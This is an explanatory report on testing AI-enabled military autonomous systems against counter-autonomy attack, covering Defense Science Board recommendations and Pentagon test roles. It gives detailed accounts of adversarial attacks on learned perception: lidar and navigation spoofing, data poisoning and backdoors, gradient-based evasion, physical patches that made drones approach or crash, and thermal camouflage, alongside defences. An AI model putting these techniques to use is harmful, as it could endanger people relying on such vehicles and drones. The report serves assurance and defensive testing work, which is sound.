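# Testing AI-Enabled Military Systems Against Counter-Autonomy Attack

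## The threat to autonomous systems and the 2020 call for resilience guidelines

An autonomous military system is a machine or program that acts on its own within limits set by people. For example, a ground vehicle may choose its own route to a supply point, or a drone may finish a reconnaissance flight after losing its radio link. Counter-autonomy is any means of making such a system fail in its mission, from jamming a sensor or shooting the vehicle to corrupting the data used to train its software. A force that depends on autonomous systems has to find out how they behave under attack before an enemy does, and testers do much of that work.

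In September 2020, the Defense Science Board (2020), a committee that independently advises the US Secretary of Defense, published the executive summary of a study of counter-autonomy. The board asked the Department of Defense for enforced guidelines to make AI-enabled autonomous systems resilient, and for guidance on testing their resilience.

### What the board found and asked for

According to Inside Defense, the study began with a June 2018 memo from Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's research chief, ordering the board to form a task force. The task force had to assess American counter-autonomy at the time and as it might be thirty years later, on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace.

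The Defense Science Board defines autonomous systems broadly, as those, physical or digital, that can act "in accordance with delegated and bounded authority". It chose this wording because autonomy tends to be added one function at a time. An otherwise ordinary aircraft may have a single function that runs without a human, and an enemy can attack that function. The board's definition of counter-autonomy is also broad and covers all the capabilities and tactics that could make an autonomous system fail in its intended mission. Its examples are physical destruction, confusing the sensors, poisoning data, cyberattack, and making the human operator lose trust in the system. An attack on the operator's trust can succeed without damaging anything if it leads the operator to switch the system off.

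The task force struggled to find US government programmes focused on counter-autonomy, with the one large exception of defence against drones. Elsewhere, the government put its effort into fielding American autonomous systems and very little into defeating those of other countries.

Strictly speaking, that finding is about offence. In their covering letter, the task force's co-chairs, James Carlini and Mark Maybury, made a separate case for protecting American systems. They compared autonomy with cyberspace, which had brought both new capabilities and new weaknesses. They wrote that to keep confidence in an autonomous system, the Pentagon would have to consider the integrity of every component throughout the system's life.

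Recommendation 4, headed "Assurance", turns this into two assignments:

- **4A** goes to the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, whose office buys and maintains weapons. That office should "establish and enforce" resilience guidelines for AI-enabled autonomous systems, to mitigate AI-specific vulnerabilities.
- **4B** goes to the developmental and operational test offices. They should establish test guidance for development, fielding and sustainment, so that these systems stay resilient against counter-autonomy attack throughout their lives.

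Only 4A contains the word "enforce". The test offices got the job of writing guidance, which binds a programme manager only if someone with authority makes it binding.

Only the executive summary of the Defense Science Board's study is public, so outsiders cannot check how the board reached its conclusions. The board's public catalogue, *DSB Reports*, lists the full study with "Contact DSB" where other entries have a document number. The summary does not list AI-specific vulnerabilities, define resilience or rank attacks by likelihood. This report therefore uses "AI-specific vulnerability" to mean a weakness that exists because a component learned its behaviour from data, and that ordinary software testing may miss. It uses "resilience" to mean the ability to withstand an attack, degrade safely under it and recover enough to continue or end the mission acceptably.

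The Defense Science Board's earlier report on autonomy (2016), which was released in full, gives some idea of the missing reasoning and already contains much of Recommendation 4. The board wanted testing to span a system's whole life and to include the jamming and cyberattack expected from an adversary. It also wanted a counter-autonomy community with a standing red team (a team that plays the adversary to find weaknesses), and it pointed to the Pentagon's arrangements for stealth and counter-stealth as a model. The board asked for a counter-autonomy community again in 2020, with the same model, so the first request had presumably not produced much.

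### Autonomy, AI and machine learning

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes autonomy, the delegation of a task to a machine, from AI, one means of carrying out that task. Under the guidebook, testers therefore judge an AI component mainly by its performance, such as how often it labels an image correctly. They judge an autonomous system by whether it accomplishes its mission, which a vehicle can fail to do even with an excellent image classifier.

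Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats older, rule-based AI as "just software", to which standard software testing applies. Some autonomous systems contain no machine learning, and many products that use it have no autonomy.

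The scope of the definition is less settled. In its 2016 study, the Defense Science Board classed systems that follow fixed rules without deviation as automated, and reserved "autonomous" for systems that can put together and choose among different courses of action. The 2020 definition doesn't include this requirement and appears to cover more systems.

Delegation can also vary within one machine. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that drives itself on clear roads, then pulls over when it detects a construction crew and signals a remote operator to steer it past. A tester has to examine both modes and the handover between them, including what happens if the operator never answers.

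### From sensor to action

The same guidebook uses a hypothetical cargo vehicle to show how the parts fit together. A learned vision model processes the camera video. A navigation program, possibly rule-based, works out the route from road databases. Another component combines their outputs and controls the brakes, steering and signals.

In more detail, the process runs through these steps:

1. **Perception.** Cameras, laser rangefinders, radar and satellite navigation turn physical signals into numbers. Software then estimates where the vehicle is and labels what surrounds it: road, pedestrian, barricade, tree.
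2. **World model.** The software keeps a running record of the surroundings, often as a three-dimensional grid of small cubes called voxels. It merges each new observation with stored maps, earlier observations and the settings for the mission.
3. **Planning.** Working from that record, planners estimate which ground the vehicle can cross and how uncertain the estimate is. They choose a path for the next few metres and for the longer route.
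4. **Control.** Low-level software converts the path into braking, steering and speed. The vehicle moves, the sensors take new readings, and the cycle starts again.

Pentagon testers call this cycle the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a term they borrowed from the study of human decisions in combat. The world model is part of the "orient" step. The Department of Defense notes that the model's design and initial settings can greatly affect performance but are hard to observe from outside.

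The loop is attractive to an attacker because errors in one part spread to later parts. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, traced this spread in a ground vehicle. Disturbed sensor data directly affects localisation, classification, mapping and the world model, and through them the planners and then the vehicle's speed, safety and navigation. If an attacker gets the perception software to report an obstacle on an empty road, the world model records the obstacle, the planner stops the vehicle or chooses a longer route, and the controller carries out the plan. The vehicle's delivery is late or never arrives, even though every part after the perception software has worked as specified.

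Clean inputs provide a rather limited test of a planner. The Department of Defense lists the risk that testers who give each component ideal inputs, without the noise and delay of real hardware, will overestimate how well the whole system performs. Deliberate deception makes the inputs worse than noise does.

### Eight places where an attacker can enter

Sensors are only one way in. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the SABER red-team programme at DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency), drew a map for prospective contractors in March 2025. It follows an AI-enabled battlefield system from the collection of its first data to its use in the field. Bastian marked eight points of entry:

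| | Point of entry | What the attacker does there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The surroundings, during data collection | Alters the scene so that misleading examples enter the training data |
| 2 | The sensors | Manipulates them directly |
| 3 | The feed from sensors to data store | Corrupts the data on the way |
| 4 | The database | Gets in and poisons the stored data |
| 5 | The AI model | Manipulates the model itself to poison it |
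| 6 | The feed to the running model | Degrades the data on which the model is working |
| 7 | The running model's responses | Probes them to extract information about the model or recreate its training data |
| 8 | The surroundings, during the mission | Introduces a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch |

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker designs to make a model misread what its camera records. The two share a line in the map, but a patch works on a model that nobody has tampered with, while a trigger does nothing unless somebody has already planted the backdoor, for instance through the database or the model itself. A backdoor attack therefore needs two points of entry, possibly years apart.

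Range trials can miss some attacks because of their timing. An attacker can poison the training data or the model before the computer is installed in a vehicle. Trials of the finished vehicle will then reveal the damage only if the testers happen to reproduce the conditions that trigger it. When an attacker probes the model, the mission under observation can succeed completely, because the harm comes later, when the attacker uses the stolen knowledge to design something else. Guidance that covered only trials of complete vehicles would address neither problem.

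The map is also narrower than the board's definition of counter-autonomy. It has no entry for the operator's trust or for blowing up the vehicle.

Bastian told the contractors that nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, and that the operational risks were unknown. The map therefore shows openings for attack that have no record of use on the battlefield. Bastian was presenting a programme meant to fill this gap in knowledge, and so had reason to stress it. But the developmental test office, which had no such programme to promote, took a similar view six months later. Its Department of Defense guidebook describes learned components as easy to deceive with small, clever changes to their inputs, and notes that few proven test techniques exist for the problem.

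### Who tests what

Pentagon policy requires developmental, operational and live fire testing of the systems the department acquires. The military services and other parts of the department conduct the tests, while central offices write policy and, to varying degrees, oversee the testing.

Contractors and government teams carry out developmental testing during design and development to find faults and check that the system meets its specifications. It is supposed to start while officials are still writing the requirements, so that they don't demand something untestable, but the Department of Defense admits that testers have often had minimal influence that early. The central office is the Office of the Director of Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments (DTE&A), under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. It produced both 2025 guidebooks and directly supports particular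 autonomy programmes.

Operational testing checks whether a system works under realistic conditions in the hands of its intended users. A vehicle might meet every specification in development and still be useless to a tired platoon in the rain. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets policy for this testing, and the Director's office issued the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). Alexander (2023) explained in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* that the Director is the Secretary of Defense's senior adviser on operational and live fire testing. The Pentagon cut the office's staff in 2025.

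Live fire testing examines survivability and lethality. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* guidance emphasizes vulnerability that could cause casualties among users, with equal consideration for the system's susceptibility to attack and performance in combat. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the live fire strategies, the test plans, and the number of test articles to buy. For AI-enabled systems, live fire testing also includes attacks on the AI, which may not involve a projectile. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the procedures for operational and live fire testing of these systems.

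Sustainment is the period after fielding, when the service that owns the system maintains, updates and retrains it. No separate test office is responsible for this period. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, the official named in Recommendation 4A, has some leverage just before it begins, as one of three officials who must approve fielding an autonomous weapon.

Recommendation 4 thus divides responsibility for one problem among three groups. If a dataset were poisoned, for example, the acquisition office would be responsible for the rule on where data may come from, developmental testers would have the best chance of finding the corruption, and operational testers would discover how it affects a mission.

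### Why a learned component strains this system

These arrangements were developed for hardware, and later for software that programmers wrote line by line. A tester can read the rule that produced a fault in hand-written code, but a learned model has no such rule to read. Its developers choose a training process and a set of examples, and the process adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, as the Department of Defense points out in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, and individually they generally have no straightforward meaning. Because the model's behaviour comes from the training data, anyone who can change the data can change the behaviour without changing the code, and a review of the code will find nothing wrong.

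Exhaustive testing is also infeasible. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions. The number of combinations is the product of the number of settings for each factor, so twelve factors with ten settings each give a trillion. The guidebook names ten factors for weather alone, not counting terrain, traffic, teammates or the enemy. At one simulated run per second, a trillion runs would take about 32,000 years.

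No aircraft has been flown in every possible combination of conditions either, and the department acknowledges that the coverage problem is not unique to autonomy. But engineers usually have a physical model of the aircraft. If a wing behaves as the equations predict at a few dozen well-chosen points, they can be fairly confident about the points in between. A learned component may have no underlying model that consistently predicts its outputs, and a small change in input can produce a large change in output, so results at two test points may reveal very little about a point between them.

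An adversary makes rare failures much more dangerous. Suppose the vision model in a convoy vehicle fails in one condition out of every million. A thousand random trials would miss the failure 99.9 percent of the time. That might be tolerable for accidents, because the vehicle will rarely meet the condition by chance, but an attacker who finds the condition can create it deliberately on every road the convoy uses. Random sampling estimates how often a system fails in ordinary use, not how often it would fail against an opponent who is searching for the worst case.

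The Defense Science Board proposed in 2016 to run thousands of simulated cases, measure performance statistically, and then test the real system at the extremes to confirm that the simulation matches reality. This approach is sensible and far better than a few days of testing on a range, but it still depends on someone having included the right attack in the simulation.

An AI component can also change after testing. The military will want to retrain a vision model when the enemy repaints its vehicles or the unit moves from desert to forest, and each retraining can alter behaviour that testers had already approved. Some systems may also keep learning during use, so a test result would describe only how they behaved at the time of the test. The Department of Defense considers such systems not yet widespread, but gives an example of the trouble they could cause, in which a vehicle gets stuck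 on fallen branches, adapts by avoiding brown surfaces, and becomes less likely to cross brown ground that is safe.

The Department of Defense says that traditional acquisition assumes a system stays static after deployment and needs no further testing. In 2016 the board called for routine evaluation of learning software throughout its life, and criticised the Pentagon's strong separation of developmental from operational testing as a poor fit for such software. DoD Directive 3000.09 now partly addresses the problem for autonomous weapons by requiring testing after changes, to show that critical safety features have not degraded. The directive does not explicitly cover autonomous systems that are not weapons, such as the cargo vehicle, for which the department recommends the same principles only as best practice.

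## Attacks on sensors and perception

An attacker can disrupt perception, the first step from sensor to action, by denial, spoofing or evasion. Denial prevents a sensor from measuring anything useful, as when a jammer drowns out satellite navigation signals or a laser dazzles a camera. Spoofing gives the sensor a false signal, so that it reports a position or an obstacle that isn't real. In evasion, the sensor records the scene correctly, but the attacker has altered the trained model's input so that it gives a wrong output.

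These attacks leave different traces. A jammed navigation receiver usually reports that it has lost the signal, so the vehicle can switch to another source. A spoofed receiver reports a healthy signal but the wrong position. After an evasion attack, an engineer who replays the camera footage may find a sharp picture of a stop sign that the software labelled as a speed limit. Only evasion depends on an AI-specific vulnerability. Jamming and spoofing worked against radios and radars long before vehicles used neural networks.

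The line between spoofing and other sensor attacks is somewhat blurry in practice. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports a test of mirrors against a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The mirrors bounced the lidar's own pulses off nearby structures, so it registered points where there was nothing. As a vehicle drove towards them at 8 km/h from about 20 metres away, six mirrors produced a dense cluster of points roughly the size and shape of a real vehicle. The effect is the same as spoofing, although nobody transmitted a false signal and the lidar measured real reflections. A person kept manual control for safety, so the trial doesn't show whether the vehicle would have braked.

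### Jamming and spoofing

Satellite navigation is easy to jam because the signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and are very faint when they arrive. A spoofer instead broadcasts imitation signals that cause the receiver to calculate a wrong position. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey of attacks and defences, describes how the vehicle then leaves its route.

A lidar measures distance by sending out a pulse and timing its echo, and spoofing exploits that timing. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and the pulse travels to the wall and back, so an echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds late makes the wall appear 15 metres too far away. In one experiment in the survey, a delayed, counterfeit echo made a lidar place a wall at the wrong distance. In another, an injected signal made the lidar ignore legitimate echoes.

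False lidar points create a false obstacle only if a learned detector accepts them as one. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes several attempts to create an obstacle in Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers replayed recorded spoofing signals and then tried different shapes, but none of these blind attempts worked. A real car seven metres ahead returned many more points, over a much wider angle, than their equipment could produce. An attacker with limited equipment therefore has to choose false points that will fool the detector, which combines spoofing with evasion.

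Lidar makers have since made injection harder. According to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*, newer sensors randomise the timing of their pulses and give each pulse a recognisable fingerprint, which stops an attacker from creating a false object of their choice. But the same researchers, from the University of California, Irvine, and Keio University, could still hide five real cars from a newer lidar, which is arguably worse than making it detect false ones. Later attack equipment can aim at a vehicle moving at 60 km/h from 110 metres away and erase at least 96 percent of the points in the attacked directions.

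Attacks can also target a vehicle's estimate of its own position. Many autonomous vehicles locate themselves by matching the latest lidar scan to a map or to earlier scans. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) identified places where this matching was fragile and spoofed the lidar of real ground vehicles there. The attack caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in all three popular localisation algorithms tested. Such attacks had often failed in cities and indoors, where the lidar has plenty of genuine features to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made them more successful there by varying the false points over time so that successive scans seemed to agree.

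The effect of such an error depends on the rest of the vehicle. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes a path from a spoofed lidar to a collision that requires the lidar to dominate when the software combines sensor data. A tester can't tell whether this condition holds by measuring the error at the lidar alone.

### The mathematics of evasion

Training a model means adjusting its parameters to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. Let x be the input, such as the pixel values of an image, let y be the correct label, and let δ (delta) be the perturbation, the list of changes that the attacker makes to the pixels. The attacker also has a budget ε (epsilon), the most that any one pixel may change. The problem is then:

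maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A positive score might mean "vehicle" and a negative one "no vehicle". When the attacker adds δ, the score changes by the sum of wᵢδᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight on input i. To raise the score as far as the limit ε allows, the attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε. Every term in the sum is then positive, so if there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

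Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, each weight has a size of 0.01, and the attacker can change each input by at most 0.02. The attacker can then move the score by 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.02 is about five brightness levels out of 255, which most people wouldn't notice. But a shift of 2 is enough to reverse the decision for any image that scored between −2 and 0.

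Random noise of the same size is much less harmful. If each input is randomly raised or lowered by 0.02 with equal probability, each term in the sum is either +0.0002 or −0.0002, and most of them cancel. The typical size of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms, so here it is 0.0002 × 100 = 0.02. The chosen perturbation has an effect a hundred times larger, and with a million inputs the effect would be a thousand times larger. A tester who finds that a model still works when random noise is added to camera images has therefore learned very little about its resistance to evasion.

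Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this linear argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and extended it to neural networks. A deep network has no single list of weights to exploit, so the attack uses the gradient instead, which shows how fast the loss would rise as each pixel's value increased. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, which takes a single gradient calculation.

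"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports an attack on a network that normally misclassified under 2 percent of a standard set of handwritten digits. The attack changed each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left the digits easy for people to read. The network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. A vehicle designed to ask a human for help only when its model is unsure might therefore not ask when it is attacked this way.

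The linearity explanation has held up less well than the attack method. If deep networks failed because they were too linear, an image and its altered version should lie in the same region, within which the network behaves like a linear model. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports an exact calculation of these regions, in which the two images lay in different ones. The network also switched regions more often in the attack direction than in a random one. The linear case still shows most clearly how thousands of tiny changes add up, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable.

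### What the attacker has to know

An attacker needs the model to calculate a gradient, and an enemy may not have it. Researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the model, and black-box when the attacker has no access to its inner workings. An attacker without the model can train a substitute, design the perturbation on that, and hope the perturbation transfers to the real target.

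Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, measured how much an attacker's limited knowledge of the target weakens an attack in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They trained a small image classifier that labelled 73 percent of its test images correctly, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method at five levels of attacker knowledge.

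| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the architecture (the network's layout) | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The architecture only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Hiding the model's architecture from the attacker helped the defender very little. When the researchers also blurred that attacker's training images to imitate a different camera, accuracy rose only from 18 to 20 percent. The experiment probably overstates what an attacker could do, because the attacker could alter every pixel digitally and, as Zhang and colleagues warn, the images may have been so uniform that any substitute would have resembled the target. Even so, the results give little reason to rely on secrecy.

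An attacker who can query a model but can't see inside it can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and observing the output. Zhang and colleagues cite FAKEBOB, an attack of this type on speaker-recognition software, which succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time when the altered audio was played over the air. They add that such tests usually put the loudspeaker next to the microphone in a quiet room. An enemy can't query a military vehicle's model in the field, but might be able to query one in a captured vehicle, and can buy any commercial component that the vehicle contains.

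### From digital images to physical objects

An attacker without access to the vehicle's computer has to change a physical object rather than the pixels in an image. The camera will record that object from many distances and angles and in different light. Subtle changes may be too faint for the camera to pick up, and a printer can't reproduce every colour. The attacker also can't control the background.

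To account for changes in viewpoint and lighting, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, looked for a single perturbation that worked best on average over many images of a sign, rather than on one image. Some of the images were real photographs taken from different positions, and others had artificial changes in brightness and shape. The team confined the perturbation to part of the sign's surface and penalised colours that a printer couldn't produce. The result was a handful of black and white stickers that look like graffiti.

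"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" reports two tests of stickers designed to make a classifier misidentify a real stop sign. In the stationary test, the classifier identified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in photographs from all 15 positions, which were between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. In the field test, a smartphone on a car filmed the sign as the car approached from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph. The classifier gave the same wrong answer in 84.8 percent of the sampled video frames. It made no mistakes on the sign without stickers in either test.

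The experiment became famous, but its conditions were easier for the attacker than those on a real road would be. The researchers had full knowledge of the model. They also cropped each image by hand, so the model only had to name the sign, not find it. With looser, partly random cropping, the attack's success rate fell to about 70 percent. A driving system uses a detector, which has to find the sign in the whole scene as well as name it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply to the experiment, argued that the attack did not work on standard detectors, but Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to a detector.

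An attack that fools a detector in the laboratory may fail against a commercial product. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models from leading brands. Their copies of the attacks worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the original research models. On the cars, 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle failed completely, and the other two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers.

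A likely reason is that these cars seem to keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack has an independent 90 percent chance of working at each, it will hide the sign throughout on only about 12 percent of approaches. An attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once, because the car then keeps that sign in memory. Even with a 10 percent chance at each of the 20 moments, it will succeed on about 88 percent of approaches. An attack on a military vehicle's world model could well show the same asymmetry, with false obstacles easier to create than real ones are to hide. Testers who rely on a per-frame success rate can therefore greatly overestimate attacks that hide objects and underestimate attacks that create false ones.

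Memory doesn't help much when each error feeds the next one. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacked drones that follow a person by camera. Such a drone estimates its distance from the person using the size of the box that its software draws around them. If the box shrinks, the drone treats this as the person moving away and flies closer. Patterns printed on umbrellas made the software lock on to a small part of the umbrella, so the drone flew closer even though the distance hadn't changed.

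When the researchers had full knowledge of the tracking model, their best umbrella designs drew the drone to within half a metre in every trial, although a person carried the drone for safety instead of flying it. The researchers then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without inside knowledge of their software. They drew a DJI Mini 4 Pro from 12 metres to within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in 60 percent of flights, but never made it crash. They crashed a DJI Neo in 60 percent of flights and a HoverAir in 80 percent, but both drones normally follow at only about two metres. Only one of the umbrella designs worked on any of the commercial drones. These flights are some of the best evidence that evasion can defeat a complete flying system whose software the attacker has never seen, but there were only thirty, all at short range and against consumer products.

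Attacks that hide people and vehicles also depend on distance and on the choice of model. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes clothing with a pattern of insulating material, which a thermal camera sees as patches of different temperature. A widely used detector missed the wearer in 80 percent of indoor images and 77 percent of outdoor ones. The experiment was well designed because it also tested other clothing. The detector missed people in ordinary clothes in 7 to 8 percent of images and people wearing a random pattern in 23 to 27 percent, so most of the effect came from the design of the pattern. The effect dropped quickly beyond 8 metres, though, and a soldier would usually want to be hidden from much further away.

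The choice of detector can affect an attack's success as much as distance does. In *VFACamou* (2026), a camouflage pattern for people succeeded between 40 and 96 percent of the time, depending on which of eight detectors was used. There is less evidence for full-sized military vehicles. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers covered a 1:18 scale model car with an adversarial pattern and fooled three families of detector in 66 to 73 percent of cases, less than in simulation. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100 percent success rate, but this may be the weakest of the three results because the researchers projected the patterns on to 18-centimetre plastic models in near darkness and used few test images.

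### Adversarial training and certified robustness

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate perturbed inputs throughout training and teach the model to label them correctly. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave ordinary and perturbed digits equal weight in training, the error rate under attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Training with random noise instead left it between 86 and 90 percent, as expected from the arithmetic above.

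The defended model also made slightly fewer mistakes on ordinary digits, but defences have not had this benefit on harder images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the best defended classifiers published by 2024 were right on about 94 percent of ordinary images and about 74 percent of attacked ones, when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. Undefended classifiers get more than 99 percent of ordinary images right and almost none of the attacked ones. The defence therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by about five points and still leaves about a quarter of attacked images misclassified, on a task much simpler than recognising objects on a battlefield.

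Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. A model trained to resist faint changes across a whole image may still fail when someone adds one large, conspicuous patch. The 17.9 percent error rate above was measured against the same fast method that the researchers used in training, and an attacker who took more time would cause more errors. A fair test of a defence requires an attacker who adapts to it, and should be done in developmental testing.

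Certified robustness is a proof that, for a particular input, no perturbation within a given budget can change the model's answer. One method for patches has the model classify many narrow vertical bands of the image separately, counting each result as a vote. If the image is 200 pixels wide and a 10-pixel band starts at every column, wrapping around at the edge, there are 200 votes. A patch 20 pixels wide can touch at most 29 of those bands. Moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up cuts the lead by two, so if the winner leads by more than 58 votes, no patch of that width can change the result.

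The proof is sound, but it does not cover a patch 40 pixels wide, and it covers only images on which the winning answer leads the vote by a large enough margin. Classifying images from thin slices also makes the model less accurate. The proof guarantees only that the attack won't change the model's answer, so an answer that was wrong before the attack will stay wrong.

Most of this work concerns classifiers. Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training or certified defence for the trackers that their umbrellas fooled. They found one defence designed for trackers, but it must clean up each image during flight and is probably too slow. A contractor could not currently meet a programme office's requirement for certified robustness in a tracking drone.

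Zhang and colleagues tried two defences that require fewer resources. The first was to scramble the input pixels in a way that an enemy would find hard to copy. This made the attacks less effective but lowered the model's accuracy on normal inputs by 20 percent. The second was to keep spare models to replace the one in use if an enemy stole it. Splitting the training data among three models made each of them weaker, and accuracy under a black-box attack fell from 18 percent to between 10 and 12 percent.

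### Cross-checking between sensors

If models are hard to harden, designers can instead compare data from different sensors. A printed pattern that fools a camera has no effect on a radar. Inertial sensors, which measure motion from inside the vehicle, are even harder to attack from outside, and Nagata and colleagues used them to defend against their own lidar attack. Their defence estimates the vehicle's movement from the inertial sensors alone and compares it with the movement implied by the lidar. When the two disagree, the software can flag possible spoofing and limit the drift. They found that this method detected the attacks accurately, and most autonomous vehicles already carry the necessary sensors.

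Comparing sensors raises the price of an attack, but by how much is uncertain. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, gives several examples of attackers who paid it:

- In 2021, researchers made 3D-printed objects that evaded every detector they tested that combined camera and lidar.
- In 2022, a second group spoofed only the lidar and compromised all eight of the perception algorithms they tried, including ones that also used a camera.
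- In 2024, a third group attacked camera, lidar and radar together with a single object.

The lidar-only attack of 2022 is the most troubling for designers because it succeeded without interfering with the camera. A second sensor doesn't add much security if the software accepts whichever sensor reports an object with the highest confidence.

Tests of sensor fusion often leave out simultaneous attacks on more than one sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a fairly thorough procedure, with eight simulated attacks on the camera and three on the radar, using recordings from real driving. But each test attacks only one sensor, so a system could pass all eleven and still fail against an enemy who attacks both at once.

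Sensor fusion can also fail without an attack. Zhang and colleagues examined the Uber test vehicle, equipped with a camera, radar and lidar, that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times, and each time it discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore never predicted that she would cross the vehicle's path. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. The RAND researchers recommend that the software keep a continuous record of each object, even when its classification changes.

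Software can also check whether one sensor's outputs make sense over time. One such defence raises an alarm if a tracked "pedestrian" moves unlike a pedestrian. It detected the basic umbrella attack of Xie and colleagues in 61 percent of cases. When Xie and colleagues redesigned the pattern to make the box shrink plausibly, the alarm rate fell to 3 percent. A second defence raised an alarm in 52 percent of cases against the redesigned pattern, but it also did so for 66 percent of ordinary umbrellas, so operators would soon learn to ignore it.

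### Evidence from Ukraine

Jamming is well documented in combat. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links and satellite navigation of each other's drones on a large scale. Small attack drones are very vulnerable to this if they need a pilot's commands all the way to the target. Both sides have responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't affect, and with software that locks on to a target in the camera image and steers the last part of the flight without a link to the pilot. A March 2024 Forbes article, which Xie and colleagues cite, already described Ukraine's "target-seeking" drones.

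Jamming a drone's link to its operator has little effect if the drone can operate without it. The defender then has to hide, blind the drone's camera, shoot the drone down or mislead its software. Russia and Ukraine both use decoys. Satellite images in 2023 also showed Russian bombers parked with car tyres spread over their wings, possibly to confuse weapons that recognise aircraft by shape. It is unclear whether the tyres ever fooled such a weapon.

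Evidence from the war in Ukraine supports strong conclusions about jamming but very weak ones about attacks on learned models, including evasion. It is hard to tell from a video whether a drone missed because of smoke, a jammed link, a poor lock or a decoy, and neither army has much reason to publish its failures. The evidence also suggests that successful jamming pushes developers towards autonomy, which makes the learned model a more attractive target.

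### Whether anyone needs evasion

Sceptics think that an enemy with jammers and decoys would rarely bother with evasion attacks. Zhang and colleagues make the best-documented case for this view. They attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet as it drove around a desert property. They gave the attacker complete knowledge of all three detection models, and in digital tests the patches cut detection to nearly zero. On the real Jeep, the patches stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Surveillance aircraft fly far higher, so they concluded that a useful patch might have to be the size of a football field.

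They also argue that even if a patch hid the vehicle in 99 percent of frames, video at 30 frames per second would still reveal it once every 3.3 seconds, which is enough to track it. This holds only if the patch's failures are independent from one frame to the next. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so I expect a patch that works in one frame to work in the next, and the gaps between detections could be considerably longer.

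Crude methods did well in their other experiments. When they attacked software that identifies speakers, a sophisticated attack lowered its accuracy from 82 to 70 percent. Adding static lowered it to 56 percent, and slightly reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32 percent. The comparison is a little unfair because the sophisticated attack was designed for software that transcribes speech. With radar images, simulated metal reflectors on top of vehicles lowered a detector's score from 57 to 32 percent, but retraining brought it back to 56. An enemy with a transmitter good enough to insert false objects into a radar image would also fool human analysts, so it would not need to exploit the AI.

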